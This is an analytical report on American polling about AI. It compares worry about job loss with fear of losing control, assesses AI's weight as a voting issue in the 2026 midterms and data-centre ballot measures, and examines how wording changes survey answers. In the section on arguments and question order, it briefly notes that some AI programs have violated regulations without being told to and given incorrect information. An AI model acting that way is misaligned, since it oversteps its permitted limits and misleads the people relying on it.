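The correlation between the concerns matters more than their order. All 16 were positively correlated to some extent. Travis M. ran a factor analysis, which tests whether many answers reflect a few underlying traits, and found that a single factor accounted for about half of the variation. People seem to have a general level of concern about AI that shapes much of what they say about jobs or control.

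Americans who are very worried about losing jobs to AI are likely to worry about losing control of it too, and vice versa, so ranking the two fears is a bit artificial. The order of the averages may depend on fairly small differences in how much the same person worries about each. Demographics didn't separate the fears well either. No trait in the study had more than a negligible link to concern about job elimination or ceding control. Spiritual people were somewhat more concerned about superintelligence, but the correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the variation.

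### What drives the order

#### How extreme the control item is

The clearest pattern is that fewer people worry about losing control when the outcome described is more extreme. In the October 2026 poll, the share seeing a high risk fell from 62% for losing the ability to decide to 33% for extinction. Clearer Thinking's participants ranked gradual loss of control six places above superintelligence. The drop was smaller in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, where 67% expected uncontrollable consequences and 58% thought AI could put the future of humankind at risk, perhaps because respondents only had to agree that this was possible.

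In each case, the two control items came from the same survey and used the same response format, so the differences must come from the items themselves. A claim that Americans fear job loss more than loss of control therefore leaves out the most important detail if it doesn't specify which control item was used.

Most of the pairings were uneven. Anthropic and ABC compared a moderate job outcome with the end of civilisation or of humanity. A fairer test would compare outcomes of similar severity, such as "many people lose their jobs" with "an AI system causes serious damage before anyone can stop it", and "almost all paid work disappears" with "AI takes over from humans permanently". None of the five surveys included such a pair.

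#### Likelihood and severity

Extreme outcomes may rank low in polls simply because people think they are unlikely. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 70% chance that AI eliminates many jobs and a 2% chance that it kills everyone. If a pollster asks her which risks are high, she'll name jobs. But a 2% chance of killing every American means nearly 7 million expected deaths, so she might reasonably worry more about extinction if she also considered severity.

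There are signs that most people don't give much weight to how severe a risk is. The ABC poll asked about the size of a risk, which many would take to mean its likelihood. Anthropic's survey asked how worried people were, which leaves more room for severity. If severity weighed heavily in people's worries, rogue AI should have come closer to jobs in Anthropic's survey than in the ABC poll. Instead the gap was slightly wider, with 27% for rogue AI and 64% for jobs, compared with 33% and 65% in the ABC poll. However, Anthropic's long checklist could have lowered the rogue AI figure, so this is suggestive at best.

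Anthropic suggests instead that people worry more about familiar harms. The most common fears in its survey were near-term and concrete, and each had a precedent in an older technology: automation for job loss, smartphones for dependency, and social media for misinformation. Rogue AI has precedents mainly in films. This explanation is plausible, but people also consider familiar harms the most likely, so the survey results fit both explanations.

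To separate them, a pollster would have to ask each respondent how likely they think each outcome is, how bad it would be, and how much they worry about it. The answers would show whether people who think extinction has a 10% chance worry about it more than about jobs.

#### Format

The invented example shows that question format can produce a gap of any size, but none of these surveys asked random halves of a sample about the same pair of fears in two different formats. Jobs tied or led when respondents rated each fear, apart from the ambiguous hacking item, and also led in the one question that asked them to choose directly. Format is therefore probably not the only reason jobs came first, though the size of the lead is much less certain.

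In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the format of the answers was enough to determine whether control or jobs ranked as the greater worry. The jobs question had two-sided answer options and the control question had an undecided option, but the subject of each question stayed the same.

#### Events since July 2026

The break-ins that AI companies disclosed in July 2026 might have moved loss of control higher among Americans' worries about AI. Three of the five surveys came before the disclosures and two came after, but no pollster asked the same two questions before and after.

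Comparing the leads is slightly more informative than comparing the raw percentages, because a panel that is gloomy about everything would raise both figures and leave the lead about the same. Between Anthropic's survey in late 2025 and the ABC poll in October 2026, the lead of worry about jobs over the catastrophic item fell from 37 points to 32, and its lead over dependency on AI fell from 8 points to 3. Fear of losing control may have grown slightly faster than fear for jobs, but the pollsters' different wording could easily account for a 5-point change.

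Experiments give a better idea of how alarming news affects the two fears. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, published three experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They randomly assigned 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain to see different news headlines about AI. Some presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others covered its immediate harms or its benefits.

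Hoes and Gilardi found that catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which remained the bigger concern by a wide margin. This goes against the argument, made by critics of existential-risk campaigns, that talk of extinction draws attention away from problems such as bias and unemployment. Reading a few headlines in a survey is a much weaker experience than months of news about real break-ins, and the immediate harms in the experiments went well beyond jobs. Still, random assignment makes this the best evidence available that increasing one fear doesn't reduce the other.

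If that holds outside the experiments, a pollster who makes people choose could report a fall in job worry that never happened. In the invented example of 100 people, a serious AI incident might lead 20 of the 55 who worried most about jobs to raise their rating of control from 4 to 5 and choose it over jobs. Their worry about jobs would be unchanged, so the rating question would still show 80 people worried about jobs, but the number choosing jobs in the forced choice would drop from 65 to 45.

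## How much AI matters to voters beside other issues

Most Americans worry about AI, but very few name it as the country's biggest problem, and there is little sign that it decides many votes. Data centres, which house the computers that run AI, are a partial exception, since over half of voters in the November 2026 midterms called them a major factor in their vote.

Many voters can fear AI without it deciding many votes, because they may care more about other issues. Suppose 70 of 100 voters truthfully tell a pollster that they are worried about AI, but 65 of those 70 care more about prices, health care or immigration. AI comes first for only five. If three of those five would have voted for the same candidate anyway, AI has changed two votes in 100.

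Pollsters can measure concern about AI by asking people how worried they are about it, but to measure its salience, they have to ask which issues matter without naming AI and see who mentions it, or ask people to weigh it against other issues.

### What people name unprompted

The best evidence of the first kind comes from Gallup, which asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and has people answer in their own words (Gallup 2026, July topline).

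Gallup's *Most Important Problem* sorts answers into categories but has none for AI. The share of adults whose answers fell into the closest category, "Advancement of computers/technology", was 1% in April 2026, less than 0.5% from May to July, and 1% in August and September.

The increase in August may be due to chance rather than the AI break-ins that companies disclosed in late July. The figure had also been 1% in April, and in a sample of 1,000 people a result of 1% has a margin of error of about ±0.6 points. A few more people mentioning technology would be enough to produce the change.

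The category is an imperfect measure of how much AI matters to voters. It could include complaints about smartphones or social media, while the answer "AI is taking our jobs" might be counted under unemployment. A person who thinks AI is the country's second-biggest problem may also never mention it. Still, if AI were a leading concern for many people, more than one in 100 would presumably bring it up.

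### Lists of issues and lists of fears

When pollsters ask voters to pick an issue from a list, the result depends on whether AI is on it. In the spring of 2026, Rasmussen Reports' *Midterms 2026* (2026) found that 48% of likely voters expected the economy to decide their vote, 17% immigration and 11% health care. The lowest figure it reported was 1%, for energy policy, and AI was not among the issues listed. Anyone whose vote depended most on AI would have had to choose something else, so the poll can't show how many of these voters there were.

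Chapman University's annual Survey of American Fears does name AI, and its 2026 results place AI alongside older worries. NORC interviewed 1,221 adults online from 7 to 21 April 2026, according to the Greek outlet Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*. AI harming the political process ranked third and AI harming the economy seventh. The table shows the shares who were "afraid" or "very afraid", with 2025 figures from Chapman's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025).

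| Fear | 2026 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt government officials | 61.1% | 69.1% |
| The US entering another world war | 58% | 55.3% |
| AI harming the political process | 51.9% | Not asked |
| A loved one becoming seriously ill | 51.8% | 58.9% |
| A loved one dying | 50.6% | 55.3% |
| AI harming the economy | 49.7% | Not asked |

The ranks are less impressive than they sound. The margin of error is ±3.79 points, and Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* (2026) notes that this makes the order from third to tenth too close to call. Several other fears fell between the two years, so with the same percentages in 2025, the two AI fears would have ranked 13th and 18th.

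Chapman University had asked about AI before 2026, although Popular Science reports otherwise. AI replacing people in the workforce frightened 46.8% of respondents in *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 10* (2024) and 49.2% in 2025, when it ranked 17th. In 2026 it ranked somewhere between 20th and 25th, judging by Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). Three newly added AI fears ranked above it, which could explain the drop. AI therefore reached the top ten in large part because Chapman asked about more kinds of harm.

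The third of those new fears, AI hurting the environment, ranked just below high medical bills, which were 18th. AI harming personal relationships was also in the top 25. None of the AI fears Marketplace lists is about losing control of AI. Harm to the political process is closer to misuse than to loss of control, since many respondents probably had fake videos and automated propaganda in mind.

About as many of Chapman's respondents fear AI's effect on politics as fear a relative's illness. It seems unlikely that the two matter equally to them, and the survey can't show that they do, because respondents rated each fear separately.

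### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. The CBS News exit poll surveyed thousands of voters at polling places that day and in the weeks before, and it included both kinds of question.

When voters picked their most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second, according to CBS News (2026). Republican voters put immigration second. When voters instead judged issues one at a time, over half called AI data centres a major factor, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Roughly nine in ten said the same of government corruption and of the cost of living.

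AI has a minor role in other accounts of the election. CBS News (2026) explains why Democrats won by discussing the economy, President Trump, tariffs, immigration and the war with Iran, but not AI. A few days before the vote, Saad (2026) reported in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that voters' top priorities were the economy, health care and the Iran war.

Voters had a more direct say on data centres through ballot measures. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that limits on construction passed in 40 of 41 cases. The measures ranged from a 180-day moratorium in Maine to a ban on construction in Ohio, though the count also includes a Kansas measure about battery storage.

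These results are stronger evidence than a poll, because people were voting on actual laws. But a ballot measure, like a poll question that names the issue, doesn't require voters to weigh that issue against others. A voter can reject data centres and, on the same ballot, choose a senator because of grocery prices.

The researchers argue that data centres also helped Democratic candidates. In their August survey of 1,000 adults, 48% of those who opposed a data centre in their community planned to vote Democratic for the House and 25% Republican. Democrats are more likely to oppose data centres, but the link remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. An effect on votes is therefore plausible, but people who had already settled on a Democrat could instead have adopted the candidate's view of data centres.

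Mother Jones' *Voters near data centers are ditching the GOP in droves* (2026) reports a shift that would fit the researchers' argument. In YouGov/Economist polling, the Democratic share among people living within about a mile of a data centre rose from 54% in May to 61% in October, while the national share rose from 53% to 55%. "In droves" is too strong, because a 7-point rise would exceed the margin of error only if each poll included about 380 people living that close to a data centre, which is a lot for a national survey.

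### Data centres, safety and jobs as reasons for a vote

A vote against data centres isn't necessarily a vote about AI safety or jobs. The August survey asked people to explain their views on data centres in their own words:

| Reason | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Harm to the environment | 28% |
| Quality of life, such as noise | 15% |
| Distrust of AI and the industry | 13% |
| Higher utility bills | 10% |

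Only the 13% gave a reason that is clearly about AI itself, and they include people who want it proven safe before companies deploy it widely. Most of the other reasons would apply equally to a noisy factory that used a lot of water. Electricity bills may matter to more people than the 10% who mentioned them. In a June Reuters/Ipsos poll that asked specifically about electricity prices, 77% were worried that AI would raise them, with similar shares in each party, according to Reuters (2026).

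People's views on AI may still affect how they feel about a nearby data centre. In the exit poll, voters who thought AI would help society were more open to having one in their area. Someone who dislikes AI in general might find it easier to explain their opposition to a data centre by citing its water use.

The main evidence on safety is a Quinnipiac question from September. Nearly three-quarters of respondents said they were more likely to vote for a candidate who supported stricter guardrails on AI development, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). The two hypothetical candidates differed only on AI, so the question can't support the public radio station's conclusion that AI concerns "could play a major role" in the midterms. Real candidates also differ on abortion, taxes and party, and few Republicans would vote for a Democrat because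 of AI guardrails. A better test would describe candidates who differ on several issues and vary their positions at random to measure how much each position changes the vote.

The importance of jobs is harder to isolate because pollsters usually group them with the economy. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, found that 41% of swing voters gave "the economy, jobs, and the cost of living" as the issue they considered most. Of that group, 76% said inflation or the cost of living best explained their choice (Corbett 2026, *Post-Midterms Report Stresses Economic Populism Propelled Democrats to Victory*). The other 24%, about 10% of all swing voters (0.24 × 0.41), had some other economic reason, and jobs lost to AI can account for only part of that share. In most polls that compare the two fears, more people worry about losing jobs than about losing control of AI, but there is no sign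 that fear for jobs decided many votes in 2026.

### Still minor, or rising quickly?

The case that AI remains a minor voting issue rests on the questions that measure salience most directly. Hardly anyone names it to Gallup, and the economy came first when exit-poll voters had to choose. Political professionals saw it the same way in the spring. When Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff in April for the three issues that would matter most to voters, 93% named inflation and 6% named AI or data centres. (They were guessing about voters, of course, and may have underrated data centres.)

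Those who think AI is quickly becoming a bigger issue for voters can point to actions as well as polls. Mother Jones reports that the website Data Center Opposition Report has counted at least 268 local groups opposing data centres in 37 states, and the climate outlet Heatmap estimates that planned projects worth more than $260 billion have been cancelled in 2026. Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas made data centres central to winning campaigns, while a Republican running for governor of Alabama dismissed fears about them in July and later campaigned on strict regulation. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 63% of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI in general, up 7 points in two years, with a 13-point rise among those under 30.

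Both readings can be right, because the evidence for a rapid rise is mostly about data centres, while the evidence for a minor role is about AI as a whole. The Fox News trend measures concern, and people can grow more concerned for years without changing their vote. Of these measures, only Gallup's uses the same question every month to track how important people consider AI relative to other issues, and it barely moved.

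How much AI matters to voters could change quickly after a serious accident. The Iran war was among voters' top priorities by October, and fear of a world war had risen from sixth place to second in Chapman's survey, a rise that one of the survey's directors linked to the conflict. But the AI break-ins of July 2026, though alarming and widely reported, had no such effect on Gallup's figures.

### Which party people trust on AI

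In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI, while 23% trusted Democrats more and 21% trusted Republicans more. The Democrats' two-point lead is within its margin of error, which is about ±2.8 points for 2,140 respondents even before weighting.

People are more willing to side with a party on older issues than on AI. In a July Pew survey, 37% agreed more with Democrats on economic policy and 36% with Republicans (Butler, 2026, *Economic issues are driving voter choice in 2026 midterms*). In total, 73% sided with a party, compared with 44% on AI. The questions differ, but many voters probably haven't yet learned their party's position on AI. Voters also disagree about who should oversee AI. In a Fox News poll, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

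Either party could gain by persuading the 39%, but the gain would be small while few people base their vote on AI. They may also be hard to persuade, since some of them presumably distrust both parties on everything. It is harder still for Republicans because Trump strongly supports building data centres, while many of their candidates distanced themselves from unrestricted construction as the election approached.

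According to the report on the August survey, Democrats now have an electoral reason to put AI regulation on their agenda in Congress. That reason is stronger for regulating data centres than for regulating AI safety. A politician can satisfy voters worried about water, noise or electricity bills by restricting where companies build data centres, without limiting what the AI inside them can do.

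## How question wording changes the answers

Question wording can change support for an AI policy by 20 points or more, mainly through the answer choices offered. Replacing one term with a similar one seems to matter much less. In nearly every version, though, more people choose the cautious answer than the opposite one.

To measure a wording effect properly, a pollster gives different versions of a question to random groups from the same sample. The groups differ only by chance, so a large gap between their answers must come from the wording. Comparing two separate polls is less reliable because their samples, dates and methods usually also differ.

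### Randomised experiments

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. Between January and May 2026 they recruited Americans with no computing background through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They analysed 815 of the 900 responses, leaving out people who did badly on a reading test.

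Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles. Two of the five reading packets described large language models (the technology behind chatbots), and two described recommendation systems such as Netflix's. For each topic, one packet described the systems in human-like terms, with phrases such as "how they think", and the other used plainer language. The fifth packet was about catastrophic dangers from AI.

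| Packet | People | Change on loss of control | Change on replacing workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 175 | −0.29 | +0.02 |
| Language models, plain wording | 162 | −0.41 | −0.01 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 191 | −0.75 | −0.01 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 190 | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| Dangers of AI | 97 | −0.14 | 0.00 |

The control column shows the change in average agreement with statements about humans losing control, on a five-point scale. The other column combines answers to six questions, such as whether AI will match human doctors within 10 to 20 years, on a scale from 0 to 1.

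Human-like wording made almost no difference to answers on either topic. Compared with plain wording, it raised agreement about loss of control by 0.03 points and belief in AI replacing workers by 0.01 points, averaged over the two technologies. Working back from the published p-values gives a margin of error of about ±0.11 for the first figure, so a large effect is unlikely.

Hou and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results were about 7 times likelier if wording had no effect on views about control than if it had one, and about 9 times likelier for replacing workers. (The alternative hypothesis allowed for fairly big effects, typically up to half a point on the control scale, so a very small one could still exist.)

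Before the reading, participants judged mild statements, such as that humans may become too reliant on AI. Afterwards they judged stronger ones, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. The falls in the control column therefore don't mean that reading about AI reassured people. Everyone got the same change of statements, so only the differences between packets are informative.

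Those differences suggest that the subject of the reading mattered. Agreement fell by about 0.35 points among people who read about language models and 0.72 among those who read about recommendation systems, a gap too large to be chance. One of the language-model articles explained that nobody fully understands how the models work. One of the later statements was about AI acting in ways nobody fully understands, so some readers may have applied what they had just learned.

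People who read about AI's dangers ended up more worried about losing control of AI than any other group, but their views on AI replacing workers did not change. This may be partly because the reading was mainly about catastrophe, not employment. The questions about work were also identical both times, so people may have repeated their earlier answers.

In 2018 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) asked 2,000 Americans which of ten applications use "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics". Each person saw only one of the terms, chosen at random. The answers differed depending on the term for nine of the ten applications, including Google Search and industrial robots, so people evidently don't treat the terms as synonyms.

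Agreement that the technology should be carefully managed was about the same whether GovAI asked about "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots". That may be because hardly anyone objects to careful management. The choice of term might have affected answers more if the proposal had been more contentious.

GovAI also randomly varied the time frame in a question about job creation and job loss. Answers for 10, 20 and 50 years were not detectably different, which makes time frames a less convincing explanation for the gaps between recent polls on jobs. However, people may pay more attention to the time frame now that AI seems closer to affecting their work.

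### Matched comparisons from 2023

In spring 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause on some AI research, two pollsters asked Americans about the pause in similar words. YouGov found 58% to 61% in support and 19% to 23% opposed, depending on the version of the question. Rethink Priorities (2023) surveyed 2,444 people and found 51% in support, 25% opposed, 20% neutral and 4% who did not know.

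Rethink Priorities tried to make its question more neutral. It attributed the letter to "some" technology leaders, whereas one YouGov version said more than 1,000. Rethink Priorities also mentioned that other leaders disagreed, and it suggests that its wording may explain the lower support.

The difference probably comes at least partly from the description of the signatories, the date, the sample or the weighting, but the comparison can't separate them. The counter-argument probably isn't the reason, because YouGov still found 60% in support and 21% opposed in a version that included one. The neutral answer can't be the whole reason, because it should have drawn people away from opposition too, and opposition was higher.

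Two other polls from that year used nearly the same wording but got different results. Support for a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines was 55% in Monmouth University's January poll and 70% in Rethink Priorities' April survey. If differences in sample and date can produce a 15-point gap, a gap of 7 to 10 points on the pause is weak evidence that wording changed the answers.

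The AI Policy Institute's slowdown questions are closer to a controlled comparison because it used the same polling firm for each. Vox reported that on the short version, 72% preferred slowing AI down and 8% preferred speeding it up. A more detailed version reportedly got 72% and 15%. On these figures, the extra detail didn't reduce support for slowing down, but the share choosing neither fell from 20% to 13%, and support for speeding up rose by the same amount.

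That would make sense if the detail gave hesitant people a reason to want faster progress. But several words changed at once, so it is impossible to tell which ones mattered, and accounts of the results differ. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) lists 72% to 12% for one slowdown question, and 82% to 8% for a question that presented brief arguments and then offered a choice between going "slowly and deliberately" and speeding up. "Deliberately" is also easier to support than "slow", since few people want anyone to develop AI carelessly.

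### Definitions

When a poll doesn't define AI, respondents have to use their own definitions. In August 2023, pollsters asked 1,000 adults to define AI in their own words and then choose the type that had first come to mind. YouGov's *AI Technologies* (2023) reports that 13% chose text generation tools and 5% chose image generation tools, so most people were thinking of some other type of AI, even after months of publicity about ChatGPT.

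A definition can also lead respondents toward an answer. When Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", 9% expected more good than harm from it, compared with 48% in Rethink Priorities' poll. Monmouth's description may well have brought hostile machines to mind, but Rethink Priorities also offered finer gradations of good and harm, and 46% of Monmouth's respondents said the two would be equal. The share expecting more harm is a better comparison, and it differed by only 10 points (41% for Monmouth and 31% for Rethink Priorities).

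Some changes to the definition of AI seem to have very little effect on the answers. In November 2021, Pew described AI as programs that learn tasks people typically do, such as recognising speech, and 37% of respondents were more concerned than excited. Pew then changed the wording, and in December 2022 the figure was 38% (Pew Research Center, 2026). By the following summer it was 52% with the same wording as in December, so events over those eight months apparently mattered far more than the earlier change of definition.

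A definition of superintelligence should matter more, because it describes something most people have never seen. The 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute is a good example. Bryson Gillette told respondents that critics of expert-level AI warn of "significant risks" and critics of superhuman AI of "extreme risks". The share saying "never" rose from 17% to 30% between the two. The technology itself probably explains much of that rise, but the stronger adjective may have contributed. (The benefits also went from "many" to "enormous", which should have had the opposite effect.)

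### Conditions and alternatives

A condition such as "until proven safe" makes a restriction easier to support. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute found that 82% of likely voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. Only 8% disagreed, since disagreeing comes close to saying that companies should build something they can't control. The statement doesn't define what would count as demonstrating control.

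The ban in the same poll was also conditional, and would have barred systems more powerful than today's only until research proved them safe. The 63% who preferred it to no regulation and the 21% who preferred it to mandatory standards were therefore not choosing a permanent ban, so the 21% is not comparable to the 30% who told Bryson Gillette "never".

The 42-point drop between those two figures came from changing the alternative. The AI Policy Institute found a smaller drop for local data centres, using identical wording for the ban each time:

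| Alternative to a ban on local data centres | Ban | Allow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow them with no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| Allow them with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% | 15% |

Support for a ban can fall 19 points in this way without anyone changing their mind. Someone who prefers regulated data centres to a ban, and a ban to unregulated data centres, would pick the ban in the first row and reject it in the second. The institute writes that support for a ban on AI itself similarly looks more like a refusal of the unregulated alternative than a call for prohibition. Headlines such as "most voters want a ban" therefore need to include the alternative that voters were offered.

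### Agreeing with statements, and with two things at once

Agree/disagree questions tend to get high figures because of acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. The AI Policy Institute's June poll included three agree/disagree statements about keeping AI under control, and 82% to 86% of respondents agreed with each. Support ranged from 59% to 78% on the poll's eight questions about federal oversight, which used other formats.

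The statements were also about different policies, so acquiescence can't explain the whole gap. An off switch may be more popular than a government testing programme. To find out how much the format contributed, the institute would have to ask a random half of its sample to choose between requiring an off switch and leaving that decision to companies.

The 2025 survey has clearer evidence of people approving contradictory things. Among respondents working in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development was their most popular approach. At least 52% must therefore have supported that too, so at least 4% of the group supported both, and probably more did. The group was presumably small, though, and some of its members may have exaggerated their expertise.

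Some poll statements contain two claims. In June, 84% of respondents agreed with a statement that the risk of losing control of AI is serious *and* that Congress should ensure someone addresses it. A libertarian who fears losing control of AI but distrusts Congress can't answer accurately, and neither can someone who thinks the risk is small but sees no harm in Congress looking into it.

The 2025 finding that 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development has the same problem, because a person can want both strict rules and fast progress. The Future of Life Institute presents the result as support for "robust regulation" and leaves out "slow". That reading is plausible, because about as many people supported regulating AI like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before release. But if it is right, the 73% is poor evidence that people want AI to arrive later.

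### Missing middle options

A question without a middle option can turn mild preferences into a large majority. In a 2023 Public First poll that offered three choices, 33% wanted to slow AI development, 39% to continue at around the same pace and 11% to accelerate it, according to AI Impacts. The AI Policy Institute found 72% in favor of slowing down when it offered a choice between slower and faster. The two polls differ in other ways, but people content with the current pace probably account for a good part of the 39-point gap. The pace questions that pollsters asked in autumn 2026 also need to be checked for a middle option.

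Middle options also attract people with no firm view. In early 2026, 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026). The neutral group presumably combines people who had weighed the costs against the benefits with people who had never considered the subject.

Polls should offer "don't know" as a separate option, and readers should check whether a report has left those answers out of its percentages. In the 2023 question about preventing superintelligence, 63% agreed, 16% disagreed and 21% did not know. Leaving out the 21% would raise the reported agreement to 80%.

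### Arguments and question order

Information that comes before a question can bring particular considerations to mind, even if it isn't one-sided or from a campaign group. A questionnaire from the Program for Public Consultation (2025), which briefs people on an issue before asking about policy, mentions that some AI programs have violated regulations without being told to, given incorrect information and treated groups unfairly. All of this is true, and a policymaker may want to know what informed citizens think. But the answers come from people who, unlike most voters, have just read a list of AI's failures.

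Answer options can also contain arguments. In the AI Policy Institute's most lopsided oversight question, respondents favored mandatory standards by 78% to 8%. The standards option mentioned preventing bioweapons and AI that evades human control, while the other option put all the responsibility for illegal activity on users. When the choice was between required and voluntary government review, respondents favored required review by a smaller margin, 65% to 22%. The second result seems a better guide to opinion on the actual policy dispute, because a reasonable person might propose either option.

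Earlier questions can affect answers in much the same way as earlier information. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) includes a standard warning that question order can influence results. There is less direct evidence for AI, but people who have just rated extinction as a reason not to build superhuman AI will probably still be thinking about extinction if they are next asked whether to build it. Order may also have contributed to the odd result that more people feared losing a job "because of AI" than losing one for any reason.

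Pollsters can deal with order effects by randomising the order. Pew, for instance, reverses "more jobs" and "fewer jobs" for some respondents, which cancels out any tendency to pick the first answer. Hou and colleagues didn't vary the order of their control statements, and list this as a limitation.

### Whether people have a view to measure

A more fundamental objection to polls on superintelligence is that most people had no opinion about it until a pollster asked. If so, no wording could reveal their "real" view.

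The objection draws on two well-known works of political science. Philip Converse studied Americans who had answered the same policy questions several times between 1956 and 1960. Many gave a different answer each time, in a pattern that looked close to random. He concluded in 1964 that many people have no opinion on such issues and choose an answer to be helpful.

John Zaller offered a less bleak explanation in 1992. He argued that people hold many half-formed, conflicting considerations about an issue and answer from whichever come to mind at that moment. Someone might remember a film about killer robots on Monday and a helpful chatbot on Tuesday, and give two sincere but different answers. Wording matters in this model because it affects which considerations come to mind.

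Several results fit the objection. AI Impacts found that the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 1% in one survey and 15% in another, depending on the framing. It also lists three surveys in which 6%, 10% and 22% of respondents said AI was already smarter than humans. Rethink Priorities wrote that more work was needed to ensure that its questions weren't eliciting "pseudo-opinions", and was already running a qualitative project on how people think about the questions.

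People also don't seem to act on some of their answers. In the poll by Jain in which 27% of voters called extinction from AI likely, more than nine in ten of those voters (25% of all voters) left AI out of their top two issues. Some may think that politicians can't prevent extinction or that it is a century away, but many probably hadn't thought much about their answer.

The usual reply to concerns about wording is that majorities favor caution however the question is worded. The AI Policy Institute points to its eight questions about oversight, where even the least popular proposal, federal national-security testing, had 59% support and 23% opposition. Random answers would be split much more evenly.

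A simple calculation shows how far this reply goes. Suppose a share r of respondents guess, spreading themselves evenly over three answers. Each answer then gets r/3 from guessers, so r can't be more than three times the smallest share:

- For standards against no regulation (78%, 8% and 14% unsure), r is at most 24%. Without those guessers, 70% of the full sample would still have chosen standards.
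- For preventing superintelligence in 2023 (63%, 16% and 21% unsure), r could be as high as 48%. Only 47% of the full sample would then be genuine supporters, though they would still outnumber genuine opponents by a wide margin.

The reply is therefore strong for oversight and weaker for superintelligence. Even for oversight, it rules out only random guessing. In Zaller's model, if most of what people have heard about AI is worrying, a cautious majority will appear under almost any wording, even if few respondents had an opinion beforehand. That majority would show that Americans are predisposed to caution about AI, but a politician couldn't count on them to resist a good counter-argument.

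Small changes in wording matter most where opinion is nearly balanced. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports public attitudes to AI with experiences of its own, using scores centred on zero. Average support was −0.13 for governments banning it and +0.20 for developers never building it. A reporter could cite the first result as evidence that the public leans against a ban, or the second as evidence that it leans towards one. Support for developers adding safeguards now averaged +1.43, which a small change in wording would be unlikely to reverse.

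Pew's trend is some evidence that opinion is stable. The share more concerned than excited was 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. But the total can stay steady while individuals switch in both directions, as Converse's work showed. Interviewing the same people twice would be a better test. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked its panel the same core AI questions in two waves in 2026. If enough members answered both times, the center could check how many gave the same answer.

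Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) reports spoken answers from 1,087 adults, recorded in March and April. The largest group, 33%, were "concerned but mixed", which most of the questions above don't allow as an answer. Slingshot's analysts still had to sort the recordings into categories, so the firm goes too far in claiming that no multiple-choice question can provide real insight into feelings about AI. But Zaller's theory predicts mixed feelings, and they help explain why the same public can look eager for a ban in one question and satisfied with safety standards in the next.

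### Whether advocacy groups get different answers

Advocacy groups don't seem to get consistently more alarming answers than other pollsters when both ask about the same thing. Only a few close comparisons exist, and in some of them the advocacy groups got less alarming answers.

- **Concern about AI, June 2026.** The AI Policy Institute found 56% more concerned than excited, and Pew found 52%. The margin of error on the difference is about ±4.6 points, and the institute polled likely voters, who tend to be older and so more concerned. It also found twice as much excitement as Pew (18% against 9%), probably because Pew offered "equally concerned and excited", which 37% chose.
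- **A pause, 2023.** About half of voters supported a legally mandated pause and a quarter opposed it, according to AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Voters Want Rules on Deep Fakes*. That is *less* support than YouGov found in its own polls, perhaps because legal force puts some people off.
- **Safety standards, 2026.** The AI Policy Institute's highest figure for mandatory standards was 78%. Quinnipiac, which has no declared stake, got 86% in September for independent standards, even if they slowed development.
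- **A slowdown, 2023.** Here the AI Policy Institute's 72% is far above other pollsters' results, but it had left out the middle option.

The institute also had YouGov repeat some of its questions in 2023 and says that the results were close. This is reassuring about its panel but is little evidence that the wording was neutral, because a loaded question would get similar results from both firms.

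Sponsors have more influence over which questions get asked and which results people hear about. AI Policy Institute (2023) openly says it will advocate guardrails on AI and on the development of superintelligence, and it has little reason to ask which medical advances people would give up for those guardrails. Its launch announcement, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*, highlights the 83% who believed AI *could* accidentally cause a catastrophe, a claim many optimists would accept. An industry group could create an equally one-sided impression by asking about curing cancer and competing with China, without falsifying anything.

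### Checks for a new poll

- Find the exact question in the topline, including any definition, and see whether the headline matches it.
- Look at the alternative. "A ban" may have beaten no regulation, or lost to safety standards.
- Look for conditions such as "until proven safe", and for two proposals joined by "and".
- See whether people could choose a middle answer or "don't know", and whether the percentages include them.
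- Be wary of very high agreement with a single statement, especially if nobody tested the opposite statement.
- Check what respondents read or answered just before the question.
- Find a poll on the same subject from a different kind of sponsor. If the two disagree, compare the wording before concluding that opinion has changed.

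## Ban, pause, slowdown or safety standards: what policy the polls support

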